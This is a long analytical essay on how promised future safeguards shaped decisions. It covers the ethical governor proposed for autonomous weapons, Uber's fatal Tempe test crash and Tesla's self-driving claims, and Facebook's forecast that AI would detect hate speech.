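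Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, mentioned the governor in one sentence of an April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, as an example of how robots might satisfy the laws of war. In the sentence before, he wrote that "some experts" think robots could comply better than people in some respects. He cited two works for this, but Arkin co-wrote one of them, a 2011 article on the governance of military robots by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, so support for the idea was a little narrower than it looked.

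Heyns still took the possibility seriously. He noted that a soldier afraid for his life may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if someone fired at it. He thought a robot might meet the legal standard if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but perhaps not if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He concluded that states should pause and impose national moratoria on certain activities related to such weapons, so his report did not use the governor to justify going ahead with them.

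After the report, campaigners pressed for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. They held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, which included a debate between Arkin and Sharkey. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), written by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that Arkin called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". He said that well-designed weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers, and that a ban would be premature. He also told the delegates that he supported a moratorium and that nobody should deploy autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law.

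In this case an advocate promised the safeguard to the forum that would make the decision, much as Rogers Morton did when he assured Congress about double bottoms. There is little evidence that it persuaded anyone. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan asked for a ban, and no country argued vigorously for the weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke about why such weapons might be desirable. Most of the states that spoke wanted "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack, which is close to the opposite of handing the legal judgement to software. The French roboticist Raja Chatila had also told them that machines would not soon be able to understand complex, changing situations.

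### The American paper of 2018

The United States had a vote in Geneva, so a promised safeguard in its official papers would be strong evidence of a link. In April 2018 it submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a working paper against a ban. The paper never mentions the ethical governor or Arkin. It lists five ways autonomous functions could protect civilians, and its examples are mostly devices that were in use or under development.

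| Claimed benefit | An example from the paper | Status in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that disarm or destroy themselves | Anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct if they miss | In use |
| Better awareness of civilians | AI that searches surveillance video | Being developed |
| Better prediction of an attack's effects | Software that estimates collateral damage in minutes | In use |
| More accurate targeting | A bomb of about 200 pounds that finds targets by radar and infrared | Being developed |
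| Less need to fire in self-defence | Microphones that locate gunfire in under a second | In use |

Guided weapons show that automation can help a force hit what it aims at. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years with hundreds of bombs, then destroyed it with a handful of laser-guided ones. But a person chose that target, and the paper likewise describes the sensors on guided missiles as finding the target "that the human operator intends to hit". These weapons are therefore poor evidence about machines that choose whom to attack, which is the choice the governor was meant to control.

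American officials ended by arguing that emerging technologies could create "entirely new capabilities" to reduce civilian casualties, and that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. Here a decision-maker cited protection that did not yet exist as a reason not to prohibit a class of weapons. The link between promise and decision is as strong as any in the debate, but the promise is much vaguer than Arkin's. It has no specification or date, so nobody could ever show that the United States had failed to keep it.

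The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), a statement to the same talks, repeated the five benefits and again left out the governor. The statement could also cite a principle the group had by then adopted, that governments should consider using the new technologies to uphold the laws of war.

The paper has a reasonable defence. Governments in Geneva had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and a loosely worded ban might have covered guided missiles, or the guns that shoot down incoming rockets. American officials had grounds for showing what could be lost under such a ban.

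### Research first or prohibition first

Arkin and his critics agreed that nobody should use an autonomous weapon that cannot obey the law, but they disagreed about what should happen while researchers tried to build one that can.

Human Rights Watch wanted governments to stop development before people lost control over the decision to fire. It acknowledged that Arkin himself thought it too early to say whether the governor would work. It was concerned that armies would probably field the weapons before anyone knew whether software could make them lawful, because robotics would almost certainly advance faster than artificial intelligence.

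Other opponents went further, calling the effort to equip weapons with a governor immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" that made research on the weapons look legitimate. They urged engineers to refuse to take part. The charge has some support in Arkin's report to the Army, which lists 26 talks, including ones to a naval weapons centre, an Air Force symposium and an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots. But Arkin openly and repeatedly said the system was not ready, and American officials made their case in 2018 and 2020 without it.

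Arkin thought banning the weapons before the research was done would be a mistake, because "merely stating" that machines cannot behave ethically does not make it true. If robots turned out to spare more civilians than soldiers do, he thought there might be a moral duty to use them. He noted that Human Rights Watch had taken a similar position on precision-guided bombs in cities. In the meantime, he wanted a moratorium and a careful, gradual introduction, and he said he would not oppose a ban if the world chose one.

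Arkin's position depends on the moratorium, because nothing else would prevent the weapons from being deployed before the safeguard was built. But he found a moratorium "hard to envision" unless someone showed that the weapons clearly broke the law, and he thought their use was probably inevitable. A government could therefore accept his argument against a ban and ignore his condition for deployment.

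Public opinion gave his case limited support. In the survey the Army paid for, 56 per cent of participants considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, 69 per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start, and 66 per cent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The sample was small and mostly young, male and technically minded. Human Rights Watch later cited the survey in its argument for a ban.

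Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the ethical governor worked perfectly. Heyns asked whether it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, even if it saves lives overall, and wrote that if so, no level of technical competence could justify using one. Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) also argues against autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Anderson and Waxman replied that what matters morally is how a weapon behaves, not whether a person or a machine fires it.

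### What the Pentagon requires instead

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive dealt with many of the same dangers as the governor, but it relied mainly on people and procedures. It required "appropriate" levels of human judgment, a phrase that American diplomats repeated in Geneva in 2014. Operators needed training, and weapons needed rigorous testing, including a search for unexpected behaviour in complex conditions. A weapon had to finish its attack within the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask a person before continuing.

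These requirements applied to weapons the Pentagon was about to buy or use, and testers could check most of them, so they were closer to engineering commitments than the governor was. Arkin thought the directive's limits on certain classes of lethal robot amounted to a "quasi-moratorium". But a Deputy Secretary of Defense had issued the directive, and a successor could change it, just as a later deputy secretary removed the deadline for cluster munitions with a memo.

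The interim safeguard is a human supervisor with the power to override the robot. Heyns pointed out that a robot can decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor may not be able to see, so the supervisor may be unable to use that power in practice. According to Anderson and Waxman, the directive was written in the knowledge that a weapon becomes autonomous in practice if its operators cannot do their job.

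No weapon in the American paper of 2018 has a component like the governor, and Arkin's own review of the field in 2017 described only research projects. Autonomous functions were common by then. Arkin cited a count of at least 30 countries that had or were developing weapons that people supervise without directly controlling each shot. Many of these weapons protect civilians mainly by attacking only narrow types of target. The American Phalanx gun, for example, shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, and Israel's Harpy drone attacks radar transmitters. The closest thing to a governor in the American paper is a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles, which soldiers can program with no-fire zones. This restricts fire only by location, and the mount does not try to identify civilians or weigh their lives against a military gain.

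Concern has since widened from weapons that fire by themselves to the software around them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks held in Geneva that June, refers to the group's research on automated digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza, some of which use AI. Arkin's governor intercepts a robot's own command to fire, so it would have no effect on software that only advises people.

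## Self-driving cars and the human driver as interim safeguard

The companies that put unfinished self-driving cars on public roads relied on the same interim safeguard as the Pentagon, a person who could override the machine. They promised a car that would drive more safely than people. Until it was ready, someone would sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when the software failed.

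Engineers distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. A driver assistance system can steer, brake or give warnings, but the driver stays responsible throughout. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least on certain roads. Uber was testing an automated driving system in Arizona. Tesla sold driver assistance and promised that its cars would one day drive themselves.

### Arizona's open door

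In August 2015 Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving vehicles. The executive order's rules for pilot programmes, as quoted by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, required a licensed operator able to "direct the vehicle's movement if assistance is required". Developers did not have to apply for a permit or report how their cars performed.

Ducey also created an oversight committee to advise agencies on "how best to advance" the testing. It met on 15 August 2016 and had not met again by the time of the fatal crash, according to the Phoenix television station 12 News. Four days after the meeting, an Uber executive emailed the governor's deputy chief of staff that tests would start that weekend and promised that "there will be safety drivers at the wheel," International Business Times reported.

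Uber made the same argument publicly in December 2016, when it launched its cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without active control or monitoring by a person. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber's cars were not autonomous because they needed monitoring at all times. He compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit, and said that with highly trained operators watching them they were "no different than any other car on the road today".

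California disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars a week after the launch. The permit was not hard to get, since at least 23 other companies had one, according to Fortune (2017). Uber then sent the cars to Arizona. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required", and Ducey promised "open arms and wide open roads".

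The decision at issue was Arizona's choice not to require permits, safety plans or reports. That choice is strongly linked to the human operator, because Governor Ducey's order included the operator in its rules. Its link to the cars' promised safety is weaker. Wegner (2016), in *Autonomous vehicles are in Arizona, and ADOT is on board*, wrote for the transport department that such cars could "virtually eliminate crashes". But when Ducey announced the members of his committee, he mentioned jobs, university research and transport options before public safety. He might well have welcomed the companies for the jobs alone.

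### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of a fixed route through Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software then repeatedly misclassified her.

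| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
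| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Its designers had also left jaywalking out of the goals it could assign to a pedestrian, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

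Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, the software held off braking for a second. During that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, though no alarm sounded. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

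The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, 1.2 seconds of braking slows a car by only about 8 mph. More than four seconds had already been lost because the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. Uber later fixed the path prediction, removed the delay and quadrupled the limit on braking. In the company's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her.

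The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

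The operator's behaviour was extreme, but people are commonly poor at watching a machine for rare failures, and they get worse as the machine gets better. Researchers call this automation complacency. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times. A human supervisor is therefore an odd choice of interim safeguard for a system that its makers are steadily improving, unless something else keeps the supervisor alert.

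### Protections that Uber switched off or cut

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, which carmakers had already pledged to make standard, and its version could detect pedestrians. Uber's engineers set it to switch off whenever their own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between the systems if both gave commands.

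Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation overstated the system's performance by assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre that re-created the crash with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The obstacle was real, but Uber could have removed it before the crash. Within nine months afterwards, Uber had changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and left the factory brake on.

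Uber also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. When its executive promised "safety drivers" in 2016, one person watched the road and another recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It said a new tablet had made the recording simpler and using one operator let it run more cars. But the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone. Arizona's order did not require Uber to keep the second person or to tell the state when it stopped using one.

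Uber already had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. They had no record of ever checking the operator in the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

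Uber delivered the safeguard it had promised and then weakened it, much as happened with the tanker rules in Prince William Sound. In both cases, a fairly good safety record may have hidden the change. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber could have taken all of these measures before March 2018, though they would have slowed development.

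### What regulators asked for afterwards

Ducey first responded to the death by saying that "we have tragedies every day on our roads with humans in the car". Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's tests and called the crash an "unquestionable failure to comply" with the state's safety expectations. But Arizona had set almost no requirements for Uber to comply with. A second executive order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies running cars with nobody inside, and the transport department had no way to check the statements. Uber filed none because its cars always carried an operator.

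The NTSB found that, as of November 2019, Arizona still allowed other developers to test exactly as Uber had. In 2021 the state turned much of the second order into law, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Pennsylvania, by contrast, issued guidance in July 2018 that asked for a second operator or enhanced training at speeds above 25 mph. Officials said the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state sent every application back for more information.

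The federal government had meanwhile offered a safeguard. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, announced a plan to have developers submit safety self-assessments, which would be voluntary at first but which the agency might make mandatory later. In its next policy, in 2017, the agency listed 12 areas for an assessment to cover, but did not require anyone to write one and said it would not approve or reject those it received. It only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to watch the driver.

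By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment to NHTSA, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, eight months after Herzberg's death. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the self-assessments and to judge whether each plan contained adequate safeguards.

NHTSA had good reason to be cautious about setting detailed standards, because there was no agreed way to measure whether software perceives a road correctly. But it could still have asked whether a company had a safety plan or monitored its drivers, and the answers would have revealed much of what was wrong at Uber. The self-assessment listed topics to cover but had no deadline, no test and no consequence for a company that ignored it.

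### Tesla's hardware promise

Tesla made its promise to car buyers. On 19 October 2016, it announced that every vehicle it was now producing had full self-driving hardware, which it said would allow a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver" (Tesla, 2016). Elon Musk, its chief executive, told reporters that checking the software and getting regulatory approval would take time. He aimed to have a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Ferris, 2016, *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*). Tesla did not make the drive by then.

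A promise about hardware is unusually hard to check. Nobody could know whether the cameras and computer were good enough until someone had written software that drove safely with them. Musk set a date for the demonstration drive, but no rule penalized Tesla for missing it.

The new cars also had fewer working protections at first. The Drive reported that Tesla would limit automatic emergency braking and collision warnings while it calibrated the new equipment, then enable them with an over-the-air update. As with Uber's Volvos, drivers went without an existing safeguard while engineers worked on a more ambitious one.

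Tesla relied on the driver as its interim safeguard. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation and paid too little attention. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent such systems from working on roads they were not designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention. Most of the companies replied with plans, but according to the NTSB's chairman, Tesla had sent no formal reply by February 2020. By then the board had investigated another Autopilot crash, in Culver City, California, and again found that the driver had been inattentive and relied too much on the automation.

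Regulators took stronger action much later. In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings for inattentive drivers. In April 2024, after more crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it worked. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that cars with the Hardware 3 computer would need a newer one if their owners had bought the self-driving option. The cars of October 2016 had shipped with an even older computer, so the original claim about them was wrong. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving was deceptive.

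Tesla has moved towards cars without a human supervisor, but long after the dates Musk first gave. It opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 Musk announced the first rides there without one.

Tesla says in its defence that it has always told drivers to stay attentive and that Musk attached conditions to his claim from the start. The small print supports this. But the name "Full Self-Driving" encouraged buyers to think of their own attention as a formality, and the company was slow to adopt monitoring that would have checked whether they were paying attention.

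Regulators relied on the human driver when they classified Tesla's cars as driver assistance. California's permit rules did not apply to any car that needed a person to control or monitor it, which is why Levandowski could point to Autopilot as a precedent. No regulator is on record as leaving Tesla alone because full self-driving was coming, so the link between that promise and the classification is only an inference. The promise did clearly influence customers' decisions to pay in advance for software that did not exist.

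### The argument from the cost of delay

Human drivers kill many people, so a rule that delays safer cars may lead to more deaths. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, made this argument in 2016. He said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, used the same argument against Rosekind's own agency, warning that its proposed policy might increase deaths by slowing the technology down.

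The most careful version of the argument comes from RAND, an American research institute. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares letting people buy self-driving cars once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

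The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of road deaths multiplied by the share of driving that the new cars do and by how much safer they are. In a year that would otherwise have 35,200 deaths, self-driving cars that covered half of all miles would save 1,760 lives if they were 10 per cent safer and 15,840 if they were 90 per cent safer.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from cars that are much safer than people. Releasing slightly safer cars early saves a large number of lives only if they are used for many years, or if their release brings the much safer cars sooner, for example because engineers learn from the extra driving. The model cannot show that this would happen. RAND explains that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, and that users have to supply those assumptions. If companies could learn as quickly from supervised tests, waiting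 would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

The argument also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. *Driving to Safety*, an earlier RAND report that Nidhi Kalra also co-wrote, suggests that this is very difficult. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same death rate r, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/r, or 275 million miles.

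That distance would show only that the car is probably no worse than a human driver. The early policy seems to require measuring the car's death rate to within 10 per cent, which would take about 35 billion miles by a similar calculation. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so their rates can be measured sooner, but a car might avoid small collisions and still handle rare, deadly situations badly. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

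None of this defends what happened in Tempe, because RAND's argument concerns cars that already drive better than people, and Uber's did not. Uber's cars were falling short of a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, according to New York Times reporting that 12 News summarised. Levandowski may have been right to argue that testing on public roads was essential to making the technology safe, but Uber could have tested on the same roads with the factory brake on and two people in the car.

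### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has come closest to delivering what the industry promised. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven with no human at the wheel with the number they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

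Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the comparison depends on estimates of how many crashes human drivers fail to report. The cars also drove only in areas the company had chosen and mapped. But serious injuries go unreported much less often than scraped bumpers, and a gap of 85 per cent is too wide for underreporting to explain. The record is less informative about deaths, because human drivers at the average American rate would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

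Waymo's crash record is good evidence that a self-driving car can be much safer than a person, but weaker evidence for releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer. Waymo's reduction in serious crashes falls between RAND's two stricter thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, and the company spent years testing its cars with human drivers before removing the drivers. Its record cannot show whether it would have reached that reduction sooner with an earlier release. It also does not show how safe Tesla's cars are, because they use different sensors and software.

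Waymo's success gives Arizona a partial defence, because the company tested there under the same light rules as Uber. Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions in its 2017 California tests, while Uber's target in Arizona was 13 miles, according to the New York Times. These counts are imperfect because companies test on different roads and can change how readily their software hands over control, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one. California required companies to report their interventions every year, but Arizona did not, and Uber's figure became public only when the Times published it five days after Herzberg died.

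## Facebook's promise that AI would find hate speech

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified before two US Senate committees. The senators mainly asked about how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. John Thune, who chaired one of the committees, also asked how Facebook told hate speech from legitimate political argument. Zuckerberg answered that AI could not yet do this well. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, he was "optimistic that over a 5- to 10-year period" AI would be able to handle some of the linguistic nuances and flag posts more accurately. That put his forecast between April 2023 and April 2028.

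Until then, Facebook would rely mostly on users to report posts and on its staff to judge them. Zuckerberg said the company had about 15,000 people working on security and content review and would have more than 20,000 by the end of the year. He admitted that this interim safeguard had a higher error rate than he liked.

Zuckerberg's forecast was an aspiration with a rough date. He did not say how accurate the tools would have to be or which languages they would have to work in.

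### What Congress did with the forecast

Thune did not follow up, and the next senator, Dianne Feinstein, asked about foreign interference in American elections. Later, Zuckerberg told Senator John Cornyn that existing rules dated from before companies had AI to find bad posts themselves. As the tools improved, he said, society would have to decide when to require companies to act before anyone complained. Cornyn said he had two minutes left and asked about the terms of service.

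Senator Lindsey Graham asked why Congress should let Facebook regulate itself. Zuckerberg said he would welcome "the right regulation" and agreed to submit proposals. In its written follow-up, Facebook included none and offered only to comment on any bill that Congress drafted.

Mark Zuckerberg testified for more than ten hours across both chambers of Congress. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek observed in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan* (2018) that no member seriously challenged his optimism about AI and that the hearings produced few concrete proposals. Some legislators did worry that the technology might be biased, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* (2018).

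The link between the forecast and Congress's failure to regulate is weak. Like Rogers Morton in the tanker case, Zuckerberg was an advocate addressing the body that could have acted, but the senators had no bill on hate speech before them. They also had other reasons not to act, since the First Amendment protects most hate speech from government bans and Senator Orrin Hatch warned against overregulation in general. Zuckerberg did not use AI to argue against a law, though he suggested that the question of a legal duty would arise only once the tools existed.

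To support his optimism, he said that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, AI systems flagged 99 per cent before any person saw it. That figure covers only the posts Facebook removed and doesn't measure how many it missed. Douek noted that Representative Susan Brooks confronted him with terrorist pages found on the site in the week before the hearings.

### How software decides what to remove

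The software that does this work, called a classifier, is trained on posts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless. It learns to give each new post a score, roughly the probability that it breaks a rule. The company then sets thresholds for these scores. It deletes posts with very high scores, may show those with middling scores to fewer people or send them to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest alone. The classifier needs access to a post's content, so encrypted private messages are a separate problem.

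Two measures describe how well this works. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the company removed. Raising the score required for removal usually improves precision, because the highest-scoring posts are the clearest cases, but it lowers recall, because the company removes fewer posts. Only a better classifier can improve both at once.

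Hate speech is such a small part of what people see on Facebook that a classifier can catch most of it and still flag more harmless posts than hateful ones. Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech (Kantor, 2020, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 10 hateful posts and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. For nine in ten of its flags to be right, it could flag only about one in every 10,000 harmless posts.

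Facebook therefore set a high threshold for automatic removal. Guy Rosen, its vice-president of integrity, argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that a lower threshold would hurt the people the rules were meant to protect, such as users who describe hate speech they have suffered or who condemn it.

### Ninety-seven per cent and three per cent

The company's best-known measure of progress was the proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6 per cent in late 2017, when Facebook began publishing it, to over 97 per cent by October 2021.

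That month the public learned of much lower figures. Frances Haugen, a data scientist who had left Facebook in May, had copied tens of thousands of internal documents, and her lawyers quoted them in complaints to the US financial regulator. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reproduces an estimate from one of these documents that Facebook was deleting "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted". The document's writer called that estimate optimistic.

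Other estimates counted views instead of posts. In mid-2019 a senior engineer calculated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for only 2 per cent of hate speech views, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3 to 5 per cent for hate speech and 0.6 per cent for posts that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

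The published rate and the leaked estimates can both be true, because they are shares of different totals. The table shows three hypothetical companies, each with 1,000 hateful posts on its site.

| Company | Removed after software found them | Removed after users reported them | Proactive rate | Share of hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 1 | 97% | 3% |
| B | 29 | 94 | 24% | 12% |
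| C | 450 | 450 | 50% | 90% |

Company A resembles Facebook in 2021 and leaves 970 hateful posts on the site. Company C removes 30 times as many posts as A but has a much lower proactive rate. Company B has the same software as A but acts on more user reports. If B stopped acting on nearly all user reports, its proactive rate would rise from 24 to 97 per cent, but it would remove only a quarter as much hate speech as it does now.

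In 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal reported that this made the technology look more successful in the public statistics than it was. Reviewing suspected hate speech cost $104 million a year, and a manager proposed "hate speech cost controls", according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules* (2021). Facebook also made it harder to file a report, though it later said it had partly reversed this.

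Facebook told the Journal that it spent the money it saved on improving its algorithms. The link between promise and decision is much stronger here than in Congress, because the company itself cited the future safeguard to explain cutting back the existing one. Uber had done much the same when it took the second person out of its test cars. Facebook made its cut in the same year that one of its engineers wrote that it "possibly never will have a model that captures even a majority" of such harms. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term.

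The software did improve, however. Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020). The company could not have reached that number by neglecting complaints. But if those pieces were less than 5 per cent of the total, users had posted more than 440 million hateful items in three months.

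### Facebook's defence

Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wanted critics to judge the company by prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech. Facebook estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of what people saw, so the estimate can include posts that both the software and the users missed. By October 2021, prevalence had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to about 0.05 per cent. Rosen credited improved AI with a significant part of the fall and said the accounting firm EY would audit the figures.

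Prevalence is a better measure, since a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm. It also reflects the company's practice of leaving some posts up but showing them to fewer people, which probably explains most of the fall in prevalence. If automatic removal prevented 5 per cent of the views that hate speech would otherwise have received, prevalence without it would have been about 0.053 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent.

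But the prevalence of hate speech is low mainly because most posts are about other things, and a worldwide average can hide a country where hate speech is common and the software hardly works.

### Myanmar and the languages without classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it performs badly in languages for which a company has collected few of them. Zuckerberg told Thune that most people on Facebook used languages other than English. At the same hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy described the possible consequences in Myanmar. The country's army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017, and United Nations investigators had recently blamed Facebook for a role in inciting possible genocide there.

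Leahy described a post that called for the death of a Muslim journalist. It had passed through Facebook's detection system and spread quickly, and the company removed it only after repeated attempts and pressure from civil society groups. He asked why Facebook could not remove it within 24 hours. This was the most urgent case anyone raised, and Zuckerberg's answer relied mainly on people. He promised to hire dozens more reviewers who could read Burmese, to work with local groups to identify "specific hate figures", and to set up a team to change the product in Myanmar and similar countries.

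Douek doubted that dozens would be enough, and pointed out that Facebook had made the promise only after local organisations rebuked it several times. She also argued that the company had a special responsibility in Myanmar, where its free-internet programme, Free Basics, had in effect created the online public sphere. Later in 2018 a Facebook product manager, Alex Warofka, acknowledged that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the site to incite offline violence.

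Zuckerberg made his forecast after the mass expulsion, so the forecast did not contribute to it. No one can say how much of the violence better moderation would have prevented, since an army carried out much of it. Myanmar is better evidence about the interim safeguard, user reports, which were supposed to make up for the missing software. Kantor acknowledged that people in areas with low digital literacy may not know they can report a post.

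The gaps remained after 2018. According to an internal document in Haugen's complaints, posts in India compared Muslims to pigs and dogs, and Facebook never flagged much of this material because of a "lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers". Hundreds of millions of people speak each language, so there was plenty of text to learn from, but Facebook would have had to pay people to label it. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes an internal study that found the company acted on 0.23 per cent of hate speech in Afghanistan.

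### The retreat of January 2025

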